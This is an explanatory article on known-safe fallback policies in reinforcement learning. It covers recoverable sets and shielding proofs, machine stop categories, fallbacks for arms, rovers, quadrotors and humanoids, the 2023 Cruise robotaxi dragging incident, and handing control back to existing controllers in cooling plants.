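# Known safe fallback policies in reinforcement learning

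## How a learning agent runs out of actions known to be safe

A fallback policy is a way of acting that takes over from a learning machine whenever the machine has no other action that it can show to be safe. Braking to a halt is one example, and leaving the controls alone or handing them to a human pilot can be others. Such a policy is "known safe" if somebody has shown, before the machine relies on it, that it avoids a defined harm from every state in a stated set. Engineers want these policies mostly for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, because some errors on a real robot or in a power plant are expensive or impossible to undo.

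In reinforcement learning, the program that learns, called the agent, acts on its surroundings step by step. At each step it observes a state (its position and speed, say), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in any given state. The agent learns by changing its policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible, usually counting later rewards a little less. The policy it learns this way is the task policy. The policy that takes over from it is the fallback policy, which papers also call a backup, failsafe or recovery policy.

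An agent must explore to find good actions, which means sometimes taking actions whose results it has little or no data on. A common method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one occasionally. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that most exploration methods don't account for the risk of the actions they try, and warned that random exploration can damage or injure the agent or whatever is near it.

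### States that an agent cannot leave safely

Trial and error works well when the learner survives its errors. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a program that plays Go, which can lose a game and start another, with programs that control physical machines. A designer can usually list the crash states and forbid them, but the states that come before a crash are harder to deal with.

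LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. It has not hit the wall yet, but no steering or braking can prevent the collision. *Inevitable collision states* defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does next. A robot can enter one long before the collision. If a small aircraft cannot avoid crashing once it is inside a winding cave, then every state from which it cannot avoid entering the cave is also an inevitable collision state.

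*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) classifies states as safe, critical or "supercritical", a scheme developed for industrial plants. A transition is the move from one state to the next under some action, and it is fatal if its reward falls below a threshold the designer has set. A state is supercritical, or a trap, if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid fatal transitions from then on. A state is critical if the agent can still leave it safely but at least one available action is fatal or may lead into a trap. A state is safe if it has no such action.

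By these definitions, an agent in a safe state survives any single action. It may not survive two careless actions in a row, because the first can move it to a critical state and the second can move it from there into a trap. The agent also can't rely on the reward to identify traps. Hans and colleagues tested their method on a small gas turbine simulation in which many states with an acceptable reward are traps.

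The word "guarantee" may make the definition too strict. If a plant has even a tiny chance of failing that no policy can remove, every state is a trap. Papers on uncertain systems therefore tend to require safety only with high probability.

### When every action is untested

Suppose an agent records what it did in each state and what happened, and takes only actions it has recorded as harmless. It is safe but never learns anything, so it must sometimes try something new. If a new action takes it into a state it has not visited before, it has no record of what happens there. Speeding up, slowing down and carrying on as before are all equally untested, so the agent has no action that it can show to be safe. Hans and colleagues use their fallback in this situation.

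A moving machine can't solve the problem by waiting for more information, because it keeps moving while it waits. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) addresses the case in which a robot has no admissible actions left but must still act. Learning how to recover only once the robot is in trouble is also unwise. *SEVI* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning on physical robots, points out that recovery actions are needed when the robot is close to failure, where experimenting can cause damage or require a person to step in. Its recovery policy therefore learns beforehand from recordings of human operators steering the robot back from near-failures.

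An agent can use data from similar states to estimate what an action will do, but these estimates are least reliable in a newly reached state, where it has the least data. Assurance of safety has to come from something other than the agent's own experience of that state. A fallback policy provides this assurance if someone has shown that the policy works there. The fallback's recoverable set consists of the states from which starting it immediately avoids the defined harm.

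### Why the agent then always has a safe action

Phan and colleagues use the example of a rover that drives towards a wall and whose only fallback is to brake as hard as it can. They give its stopping distance as *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* is its deceleration. At 2 m/s and with a deceleration of 1 m/s², that is 2 metres. The recoverable set includes every state in which the wall is farther away than the stopping distance.

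Before executing an action proposed by the task policy, the agent works out every state the action could lead to. If all of these states are in the recoverable set, it executes the action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback's action.

Suppose the rover moves at a steady 2 m/s, checks its action every tenth of a second, and starts 2.5 metres from the wall. The task policy's proposed action is to keep going. That would leave the rover 2.3 metres from the wall after one step, which is more than the 2 metres it needs to brake, so it keeps going. At the next check, the predicted distance is 2.1 metres, so it keeps going again. At the third check, the predicted distance is 1.9 metres, which is too short, so the rover brakes while it is still 2.1 metres away and stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

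That the rule works for any number of steps follows by induction. Write *R* for the recoverable set.

1. The agent starts in a state in *R*.
2. Suppose that at some step it is still in *R*. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is in *R*, because every possible next state is.
3. If the action fails the check, the fallback acts. Started from the present state, the fallback avoids harm from now on, so it also avoids harm from the next state on, and that puts the next state in *R* too.
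4. Either way the agent is in *R* at the following step, and by repetition at every step after that.

No state in *R* is harmful, and the fallback is available from each of them, so the agent never runs out of safe actions. Bastani (2019) proved a theorem of this form for robots in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) reduced the argument to two facts, that recoverable states are safe and that the fallback never leads out of them. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version for systems in which one action can have several outcomes, and requires that the fallback controller work from all of them.

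A computer cannot simulate an infinite future, so in practice the proof relies on the fallback reaching a state where the robot can stay indefinitely without harm. Bastani uses such resting states, which include a walking robot standing upright and a quadcopter hovering. If a simulation shows that the fallback reaches a resting state within a fixed number of steps, with no harm on the way, the robot can remain there safely. This check also takes much less work than searching for every trap state. One simulation can determine whether a state is in the recoverable set, because that depends only on the fallback policy. LaValle knew of no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state lies in the region of inevitable collision, since that depends on everything the robot could do.

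The argument holds for any task policy, even one that is half trained, wrong or random, so it is useful for an agent that is still exploring. An action that nobody has tried can pass the check, because the check depends only on where the action can lead.

The argument also doesn't guarantee progress, since a rover that never leaves its parking place satisfies it. Bastani notes that if the fallback is defined only for robots already at rest, the recoverable set contains only the resting states and the robot never moves.

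### What the argument assumes

A fallback policy needs the agent to start inside the recoverable set. Bastani assumes a start in a state from which the fallback can keep the agent safe indefinitely, and Hans and colleagues require exploration to begin in a safe state. Methods that let the set of permitted states grow as data come in also need a safe start. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves by induction that each newly admitted state is safe, given a limit on how fast safety can change between neighbouring states, but the proof assumes that the initial set is safe.

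The guarantee also needs the prediction to cover everything that can happen next. Bastani's theorem assumes known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception, so the robot knows how it moves and where the obstacles are. If a pedestrian steps out and the prediction didn't include pedestrians, the agent may end up outside the safe set even though every check passed. When the dynamics are uncertain, the guarantee is only probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accepts states from which the fallback recovers with high probability, and keeps the total risk small. The total matters because small risks add up over many checks. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong check in 1,000 steps can be as high as 1 in 10.

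The fallback must also execute as intended. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, writes that engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that otherwise isolated components can still fail together if their power supply fails. It also calls for enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching.

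A delay alone can make the rover's fallback unsafe. Suppose the brakes engage half a second after the rover decides to brake. At 2 m/s the rover covers another metre in that time, so it needs 3 metres to stop instead of 2. If it is again 2.5 metres from the wall, it is already outside the recoverable set, although the first calculation gave it half a metre to spare. Even if it decides to brake at once, it will hit the wall at 1 m/s. The check assumed a fallback that brakes immediately, but the rover's actual fallback coasts for half a second and then brakes.

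Once the fallback's definition includes the delay, the recoverable set is correct. At 2.5 metres, the rover may then travel at no more than about 1.8 m/s, instead of the 2.2 m/s the first calculation allowed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and at 4 m/s the rover needs 10 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the delay. Phan and colleagues build in margins for a similar reason. Their simulated rover can stop from its top speed within 20 centimetres, but they count it as recoverable at that speed only if its sensors show at least 41 centimetres of free space. The extra distance consists of a required clearance and one centimetre for what the sensors might miss between their lines of sight.

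Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out in their review, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in how the problem is set up. A proof about the rover therefore applies only to the rover as the equations describe it.

### Safe from where?

When a paper describes an agent as always safe, "always" normally means at all times, not from every starting state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety filter, the component that checks actions and overrides them, as keeping the system safe when it starts in a prescribed set of states. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) deals with robots that have lost some of their sensor information. These robots generally cannot have a fallback that satisfies every constraint for all time, but one can often find a subset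 of states in which they stay safe. The simplest example is a vehicle at zero altitude and zero velocity whose fallback is to issue no commands.

The set also depends on which fallback is chosen. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares stopping with swerving for a vehicle that moves at 2 m/s and can accelerate by at most 0.5 m/s² in any direction. The vehicle therefore needs 4 metres to stop. It can't stop in time for a narrow obstacle 3 metres ahead, but it can swerve past if it has to move only half a metre sideways. It can stop before a long wall 5 metres ahead, which it couldn't avoid by swerving.

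The recoverable set is defined for one particular fallback, so a state outside it need not be a trap, which is a state from which no policy can be sure of avoiding harm. The rover 2.5 metres from the wall cannot brake in time, but on open ground it might be able to turn. An agent that stays inside the set therefore gives up some states that another policy could have handled, because it has a safety proof only for the fallback.

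### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers had the arrangement before reinforcement learning did. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe the Simplex architecture, which they developed so that factories and defence systems could replace control software while it was running. They describe a plant manager who refused a proven improvement because the last code change had stopped production. The usual protection was to run several copies of a program and follow the majority output. This made upgrades nearly pointless, because a new version has no effect while it is in the minority and, if it is faulty, brings the system down once it is in the majority. Sha and colleagues already sorted a plant's states by danger into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous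 states in between.

The title of Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, became the principle's slogan. Sha's student Crenshaw (2008) describes the design as a switch between a subsystem built for high assurance and one built for high performance. Sha's later paper explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The system runs the fast program, checks that its output is in order, and uses the slow program if the output is wrong or late, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

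A command to an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is the right command. But one can check whether the aircraft will still be in a condition that the simple controller can handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a second one based on the control laws of the 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years. While the sophisticated controller is flying, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the limits in which the second one can keep it stable. In reinforcement learning, the states within those limits are called a recoverable set.

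Hans and colleagues at Siemens applied the same arrangement to an agent that is still exploring, and called their fallback a "backup policy". They cite none of the Simplex papers. They paired the backup policy with a safety function, which estimates how dangerous an action is before the agent takes it, and wrote that having both essentially solved the problem of safe exploration. That was optimistic, because their agent learns the safety function from data, and they left open how to estimate its errors.

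## Stopping as the fallback

Engineers usually consider stopping first because it leads to a resting state, which the proof in the previous section relies on. Stopping is a safe fallback if the machine can stay where it comes to rest and does no harm on the way there. A lorry that halts on a railway crossing fails the first condition, and one that skids into a queue of cars before halting fails the second.

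The second condition is easy to forget because people tend to think of a stop as instantaneous. Schneider Electric, which makes motor drives, warns its customers to make sure a machine cannot hurt anyone or damage anything while it coasts to a stop, and to keep people out of its reach until it has stopped.

### Cutting the power, or braking first

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives them in a line each:

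- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to a standstill, and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a standstill and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment, but it gives up control of the path. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, written for one of the company's robot arms, describes this stop as uncontrolled because each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm continues along that path until it stands still. This makes a category 1 stop easier to show to be safe, because a program can check the known path for obstacles in advance instead of checking everywhere the arm might swing. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm has exceeded a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault,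 since controlled braking shouldn't be relied on in those cases.

Robot standards also distinguish stops by purpose. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-1 for industrial robots, has separate clauses for emergency stops, protective stops and normal stops, as well as for holding a position, loss of power, monitoring a standstill, and limiting stopping time and distance. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard for red emergency stop buttons, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the machine must stay stopped until somebody resets it by hand at the place where the stop was triggered. Resetting by hand would hardly be practical for a learning agent that needed its fallback many times an hour.

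The protective stop, which a safety device triggers automatically, is a closer match. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the companion standard for complete robot installations requires both stops and sets a higher default reliability for the protective stop. The higher default makes sense if people are meant to depend on the protective stop every day and press the button only when something else has failed.

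### A fixed arm near people

A robot arm bolted to a table is about the easiest robot to stop, because it can't fall over or roll away. The difficulty is keeping a person beside it safe. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) simulated a six-joint arm on a table where a person is working. The task policy chooses a new target position for the joints every 200 milliseconds, and a separate program, the shield, checks the motion every 4 milliseconds.

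Before the arm executes the next 4 milliseconds of its planned motion, the shield plans a failsafe trajectory, which starts where that piece of motion ends and brakes the arm to a full stop along the same path. The shield then checks whether the space the arm could sweep before it stops overlaps the space the person could reach in the same time. The arm may go ahead if there is no overlap; otherwise, it follows the failsafe trajectory that passed the check one step earlier. The arm starts at rest and every failsafe trajectory ends at rest, so the arm always has a verified way to stop.

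The volume around the person is based on a machine-safety standard's assumption that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. The faster the arm can brake, therefore, the closer to people it can work. In ordinary motion, Thumm and Althoff limit each joint's acceleration to 2 rad/s², which is gentle on the machine. For the failsafe trajectory, they allow 10 rad/s² and let braking begin much more abruptly. A joint moving at its top speed of 2 rad/s then stops in a little over 0.2 seconds, during which a hand can travel about 45 centimetres. Under the gentler limits, stopping would take about 1.1 seconds and the hand could travel more than 2 metres, so the shield would have to halt a fast-moving arm whenever anybody stood at the table.

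In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions while a recorded human figure walked up and worked with a wrench. Without the shield, the arm hit the figure in about 20% of episodes. With it, the arm never hit the figure while moving, and both versions reached their target in about 65% of episodes. In the second experiment, the figure stood in the direct path to the target. The shielded agent learned to go around the figure, while the agent without a shield kept colliding and never learned to do so.

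These results come from simulation, and they assume that a motion-capture or similar system locates the person's body within a known error and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. They also concern an arm that is supposed to avoid contact. Stopping helps less when the arm's job involves touching things, because an arm that halts with someone's hand pinned under its gripper keeps pinning it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, lists weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact among the field's persistent gaps.

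### Passive safety

About 10% of the shielded episodes in the first experiment ended with the human figure walking into the arm after it had stopped, which Thumm and Althoff call a safe collision. A real person would probably have walked around the arm. But no stopping rule can prevent this kind of contact, because it controls only the arm and not the person.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers often weaken their safety specifications to passive or legal safety, so that unavoidable violations caused by others don't count against the agent. A robot is passively safe if it is at rest before any collision happens. Legal safety applies to road traffic, where a car that obeys the rules isn't at fault if another driver hits it.

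Moving obstacles make it necessary to weaken the definition of harm. If any contact counts as harm, and a rover shares a closed room with a person who might do anything, no policy can prevent the person from cornering the rover and walking into it. Every state is then a trap state, the recoverable set is empty, and the safety check rejects every action, including standing still. If only contact with a moving rover counts as harm, standing still is harmless by definition, and the recoverable set contains every state from which the rover can brake to a stop before anybody reaches it.

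The weaker promise still demands a lot of room. If the rover moves at speed *v* and brakes at *a*, it needs a time of *v*/*a* to stop. A person approaching head-on at speed *w* covers *wv*/*a* in that time, so the gap between them must be more than

*v*²/(2*a*) + *wv*/*a*.

The rover from the previous section needs 2 metres to brake in front of a wall, but 6 metres in front of a person who may walk towards it at 2 m/s. At half the speed it needs 2.5 metres. The distance the person can walk while the rover brakes is proportional to the rover's speed, and at low speeds it makes up most of the gap, so a slow robot in a crowd still has to keep its distance or stop often. In Thumm and Althoff's first experiment, about 25% of the shielded episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the target.

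Passive safety also doesn't restrict where the robot stops or how suddenly. A car that brakes to a halt just in front of a lorry is passively safe, because it is at rest before the lorry hits it. So is a robot that stops in the doorway of a burning room, even though it blocks the way out. A stricter definition of harm would require the robot to leave others enough time to stop too, but this would shrink the recoverable set.

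### Wheels, rotors and legs

A robot with three or more wheels on level ground can use any of the stop categories if it has room to brake. On a slope, cutting the power is safe only if doing so engages the brakes. A two-wheeled robot that balances by driving back and forth falls over without power, so its resting state is leaning on a stand or lying down.

Even when a wheeled robot could stop, another fallback sometimes works better. In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that looks for its charging station on a square table. At each step, it can move forward or turn on the spot. If it gets too close to an edge while facing it, the fallback takes over and turns the robot until it no longer faces that edge.

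Stopping would be just as safe here, since the simulated robot has no momentum and turning doesn't move it any closer to the edge. But a task policy that selected the forward action would keep selecting it, and the robot could sit at the edge until the episode ended after 2,000 steps. Turning away leaves the robot able to move forward safely again. A robot directly facing an edge needs 16 turns before it no longer points toward that edge at all. The designer still has to account for corners, where a robot that turns away from one edge may end up facing the other. If the fallback chose its turning direction again at each step, the robot could get stuck there, safely turning back and forth forever.

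Turning works because the table is flat and still, and the robot moves only when told to. A real robot that was already moving would have to brake first, so the fallback would have to begin far enough from the edge to leave room for braking.

A quadrotor crashes if its power is cut in flight. From a height of 10 metres it falls for about 1.4 seconds and lands at roughly 14 m/s, if air resistance is small. The equivalent of a category 2 stop is to hover, and the equivalent of category 1 is to land and then switch off the motors. Bastani treats hovering as a resting state, which is reasonable for the few seconds the agent might need to recover, but the battery eventually runs down. A quadrotor hovering at 30 metres that descends at 1 m/s has to keep enough charge for 30 seconds of flight, plus a margin. The state should therefore include battery charge, and the recoverable set covers a smaller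 range of heights as the charge falls.

Hovering in place also requires a position estimate, so the quadrotor may be unable to do it if the fallback took over because the position sensor failed. Even when it can hover, its rotors can injure a person who walks into them, so the argument for passive safety, that a stationary machine is harmless to touch, doesn't apply. Landing removes this problem if the ground below is clear and dry.

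A humanoid robot has the same problem. Standing upright, another of Bastani's resting states, requires power, working joints and a controller that keeps correcting the robot's balance. If the robot loses power, it falls. The top of a rigid pole of height *L* that tips over from upright hits the ground at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, or about 7 m/s for a height of 1.7 metres. A real robot would fold at the joints and fall differently, but anyone standing within its height of it would still be in danger. In the terms used for the rover, a category 0 stop gives a humanoid a stopping distance at least as long as its body, in an uncontrolled direction.

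A walking robot that freezes its joints in mid-stride may fall, because for part of each step its weight is outside its feet and it must put the next foot down to stay up. To stop, it has to take another step or two, stand, and then preferably crouch or sit, so that it can lose power without falling far. Any of these stages can fail. The last resort is a controlled fall, in which the robot turns away from people and bends its joints to hit the ground more slowly. This reduces the harm, but a policy that ends in a fall counts as known safe only if the engineers have defined harm to exclude such a fall.

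The industrial ISO standard doesn't settle these cases, because it excludes airborne robots and service robots in places open to the public. It assumes a workplace with trained adults and no passers-by. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* that pressing the emergency stop solves the problem in a closed factory or laboratory, but in a home or a café the people and the robot still have to deal with what happens next.

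A self-driving car can stop almost anywhere on a public road, but there are few places where it can safely stay. A car halted in a traffic lane may cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance. Designers therefore prefer the car to pull over, which requires it to keep driving for a while in a situation that its software has just flagged as abnormal.

| System | Fallback | Resting state | What defeats it |
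|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Brake along the planned path | Standing still | People faster than assumed; a person already pinned |
| Wheeled robot | Brake | Standing still on level ground | Slopes, slippery floors, late braking |
| Table-top robot | Turn away from the edge | Any spot on the table, if it doesn't move | Momentum; changing direction in corners |
| Quadrotor | Hover, then land | On the ground, motors off | Empty battery, lost position, people below |
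| Humanoid | Finish the step, stand, crouch | Sitting or lying down | Loss of power or balance before it is down |
| Car | Stop in lane, or pull over | Parked off the road | Traffic behind; something in the way of the manoeuvre |

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco carried out such a manoeuvre with a woman under it. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The best public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They aren't fully independent, since Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). Both reports also exclude safety engineering practice from their scope. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a study by a safety engineer, combines their timelines and draws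 engineering conclusions.

A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her about a quarter of a second later. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Then it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

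The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the term means only a "stable stopped" condition, which need not carry the lowest risk available. The software had classified the collision as a side impact. After an ordinary side impact, a car that can still drive may well be safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, so pulling over was a defensible fallback given that classification.

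The fallback was designed for a car that was free to move, with nothing under it or caught on it, and the taxi was not. In the terms of the previous section, the recoverable set for pulling over contains only states in which the whole way to the kerb is clear, including the space beneath the car. The taxi's state at 1.78 seconds wasn't in that set. The taxi was already at rest, but it moved to reach a resting state that its designers considered better. Staying where it was would have avoided the dragging, though not the injuries from the first impact.

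A side camera could have provided a warning. Koopman reports that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to it throughout, and that the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors that Exponent blamed for the car driving on: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the failure lay in what the system could recognise and in a rule that let the car move on that basis.

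A second fallback, which needed much less understanding of the scene, limited the dragging. At 3.8 seconds a front wheel began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds the car entered a degraded mode because of the wheel slip, and at 8.8 seconds it stopped for good, still without recognising that anyone was underneath. Without this fallback, according to the reports, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The degraded mode supposedly triggers an "immediate stop", but Koopman found from Exponent's own description that it slows the car gradually.

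Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote operator's permission to move again, and Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. A rule that a car stays put after any impact with a possible pedestrian would lead to some blocked roads and collisions from behind. But wrongly moving is the worse error, because the car may drag somebody and be unable to tell, while a stationary car is an obstacle that other drivers can usually see. A fallback that involves motion therefore needs stronger evidence about the surroundings than one that doesn't, and a car tends to have worse evidence after a collision than before it.

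### A stop that works from everywhere

Theoretical papers often avoid all these difficulties by assuming a perfect stop. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, do so openly in an algorithm called MASE. They write *â* for an emergency stop action and *s*₁ for the safe state in which each episode, or training run, begins, and they assume that

*P*(*s*₁ | *s*, *â*) = 1 for every state *s*.

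The emergency stop always returns the agent to the start, wherever the agent is. The agent may use this action only if it can't find another that is safe enough.

The agent estimates the safety cost of each available action as a number μ between 0 and 1, with an error margin Γ. It may take an action if μ + Γ is no higher than the current limit. With a limit of 0.1, an action with an estimated cost of 0.05 and a margin of 0.02 passes. An action with an estimated cost of 0.06 and a margin of 0.05 fails, although its true cost is probably within the limit. If every action in the new state fails, the agent stops before it has done anything unsafe, and a new episode begins.

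Wachi and colleagues point out that the hardest part of their problem is that there may be no safe action at all, for example if the limit is 0.1 and every action scores 0.5. Assuming that *â* is always available rules this out. They prove that the agent stays within the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ if all the error margins hold together with that probability. The agent can recover from every state, so it doesn't need a model of how the system moves or a calculation of which states are recoverable. Wachi and colleagues also prove that the best policy with the emergency stop is the same as the best policy without it if the error margins become small enough, the penalty for stopping is large enough, and the best safe policy keeps a little below the limit.

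Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of tests. MASE kept within the safety limit in every episode, while three conventional methods broke it repeatedly. Its final reward was lower than that of the other methods, and the researchers attribute this to cautious stops that kept the agent from exploring.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that the emergency stop is a restrictive assumption because it can effectively "stop time" at any state. For example, if the rover takes the action *â* while travelling at 2 m/s ten centimetres from the wall, at the next step it is back at its starting place, at rest, with no allowance for braking distance. A simulator can do this by overwriting the state, but a vehicle has to pass through all the states in between.

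Wachi and colleagues defend the assumption as natural for safety-critical applications, where calling in a human is usually better than risking a violation. They concede that such help can be expensive in hazardous places, and that an agent there would have to learn its own way back to the start, which they leave to future work. The larger problem is that the assumption requires an instant stop as well as a recovery that can take any amount of time. Paying for human help provides only the recovery, because a person can carry a stranded robot back to its starting point but can't do so while it is skidding towards a wall.

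Wendl and colleagues replace the stop with a conservative policy that the agent has from the start, perhaps trained in a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, switches to this policy early enough to keep the total expected cost within a budget. The fallback takes time to act, and any harm it does during that time counts toward the total. They must assume that such a policy exists and performs as required under every model of the system that fits the prior knowledge. This is also a strong assumption, but engineers can test it on a particular machine.

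MASE's assumption is more realistic for some systems than for others. It is nearly true for the table-top robot, which has no momentum and can wait at the edge for someone to pick it up. It is a fair approximation for an arm with fast brakes if the arm keeps far enough away from people. In general, one can repair the assumption by restricting it to the recoverable set of the real stop, but the agent then needs to calculate which states are in that set, which it did not have to do when the stop was assumed to be perfect.

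## Doing nothing or returning to the existing controller

A server room's cooling has to keep working while the computers are running, even when the learning agent has no action that it can show to be safe. For systems like this, designers often choose a fallback in which the agent stops intervening. Whether this is safe depends on what the system does without the agent.

### What "nothing" means

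Suppose a tank holds 200 litres of water in a room at 20 °C. The water loses 50 watts for each degree it is warmer than the room, so keeping it at 60 °C takes 2 kilowatts. The agent is heating it at the full 5 kilowatts. When the water reaches 60 °C, the agent runs out of actions known to be safe and does nothing. The outcome depends on how the designer defined "doing nothing".

| What "nothing" means | What the heater does | Water after five hours |
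|---|---|---|
| Apply no power | Stays off | About 34 °C |
| Repeat the last command | Stays at 5 kW | Almost boiling |
| Keep the last set-point (the target a thermostat aims for), here 60 °C | Drops to 2 kW | 60 °C |
| Send nothing, and leave the tank to its night programme, which aims for 45 °C | Stays off for about two hours, then runs at 1.25 kW | 45 °C |

No option in the table is safe for every tank. If the harm to avoid is scalding, switching the heater off is safe indefinitely. If the heater is there to keep wax from setting at 40 °C, switching it off causes harm after a little over three hours. Keeping the last set-point is only as safe as that set-point. If the agent was trying out 95 °C when it switched to the fallback, the tank would stay set to 95 °C.

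In *SINERGYM* (2024), a simulator for testing control of energy use in buildings, a user can give the agent an empty set of actions. The building then runs on its default controller, which in one simulated data centre heats to 20 °C and cools to 23 °C. An agent trained there would learn that inaction is harmless, which would be wrong for equipment that switches off when it stops receiving commands.

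### When a system can be left alone

Doing nothing is a safe fallback if the system, with no action from the agent, stays in acceptable states or returns to them without causing harm on the way. The states from which this holds are the recoverable set for doing nothing. The condition must hold under whatever else acts on the system, such as the weather or the people using it.

Keeping the tank's heater off meets the condition if harm means water above 80 °C. Nothing else heats the water, so from any temperature between 20 °C and 80 °C it can only cool towards room temperature.

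Turning off the cooling in a server room is not a safe fallback. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a room whose servers draw about 555 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. If the room held 1,000 cubic metres of air and nothing else absorbed the heat, the air would warm by a degree about every two seconds. Racks and walls slow the warming, but the temperature keeps rising until somebody restores the cooling or shuts down the servers. Leaving the fans at their last speed works much better, though only until the servers get busier.

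Stopping can also fail in software. If a program halts halfway through moving records from one database to another, some records may be in both places or in neither. The fallback is then to restore the last consistent state, which database software does by grouping changes and undoing the whole group if it can't complete every change. Restoring a saved copy reverses only changes to what the copy covers, so it can't recall an email, and restoring an old copy may erase work other people have done since.

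### Returning a plant to its old rules

The usual fallback in industry is to return control to the existing controller. Most plants, including gas turbines, had one before they had a learning agent.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane did this at two sites. One was a plant that makes chilled water for a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Hand-written rules had decided which machines to run and at what set-points. Every five minutes, the agent proposed up to 12 of these settings instead. The controllers inside each machine still worked towards the set-points, so the agent replaced only the top layer of the old system.

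The old rules ran the plant by default, and the agent took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or had no action to propose. Either side could switch the agent off by hand, and it then stayed off until Trane switched it back on.

The agent could run out of actions because it filtered them strictly. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed limits. Ten neural networks then predicted how each combination would affect 24 measured quantities, such as water temperatures. The agent added the standard deviation of the networks' predictions to their average and rejected the combination if the sum broke a limit. For example, if the water limit were 45 °F, an average prediction of 44.5 °F with a standard deviation of 0.8 °F would fail, because the sum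 is 45.3 °F.

Sometimes the limits contradicted one another, so no combination was left. The building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. The engineers also found that the old rules took actions the agent's constraints forbade, and that both controllers broke the constraints on measured quantities at comparable rates. So the fallback didn't fully satisfy the specification the agent had to meet.

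This makes it doubtful whether the old controller counts as known safe. Its long record is good evidence for the states that its rules tend to produce, but a learning agent saves energy by moving to other states. This one made colder condenser water than the rules did. An agent could also hand back control when a chiller, one of the machines that cool the water, is unavailable. Chillers mustn't switch on and off more than once every two hours, so if the agent turned one off just before a hot afternoon, the old controller would take over without it. Luo and colleagues used separate hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run, which made learning easier and also reduces this risk.

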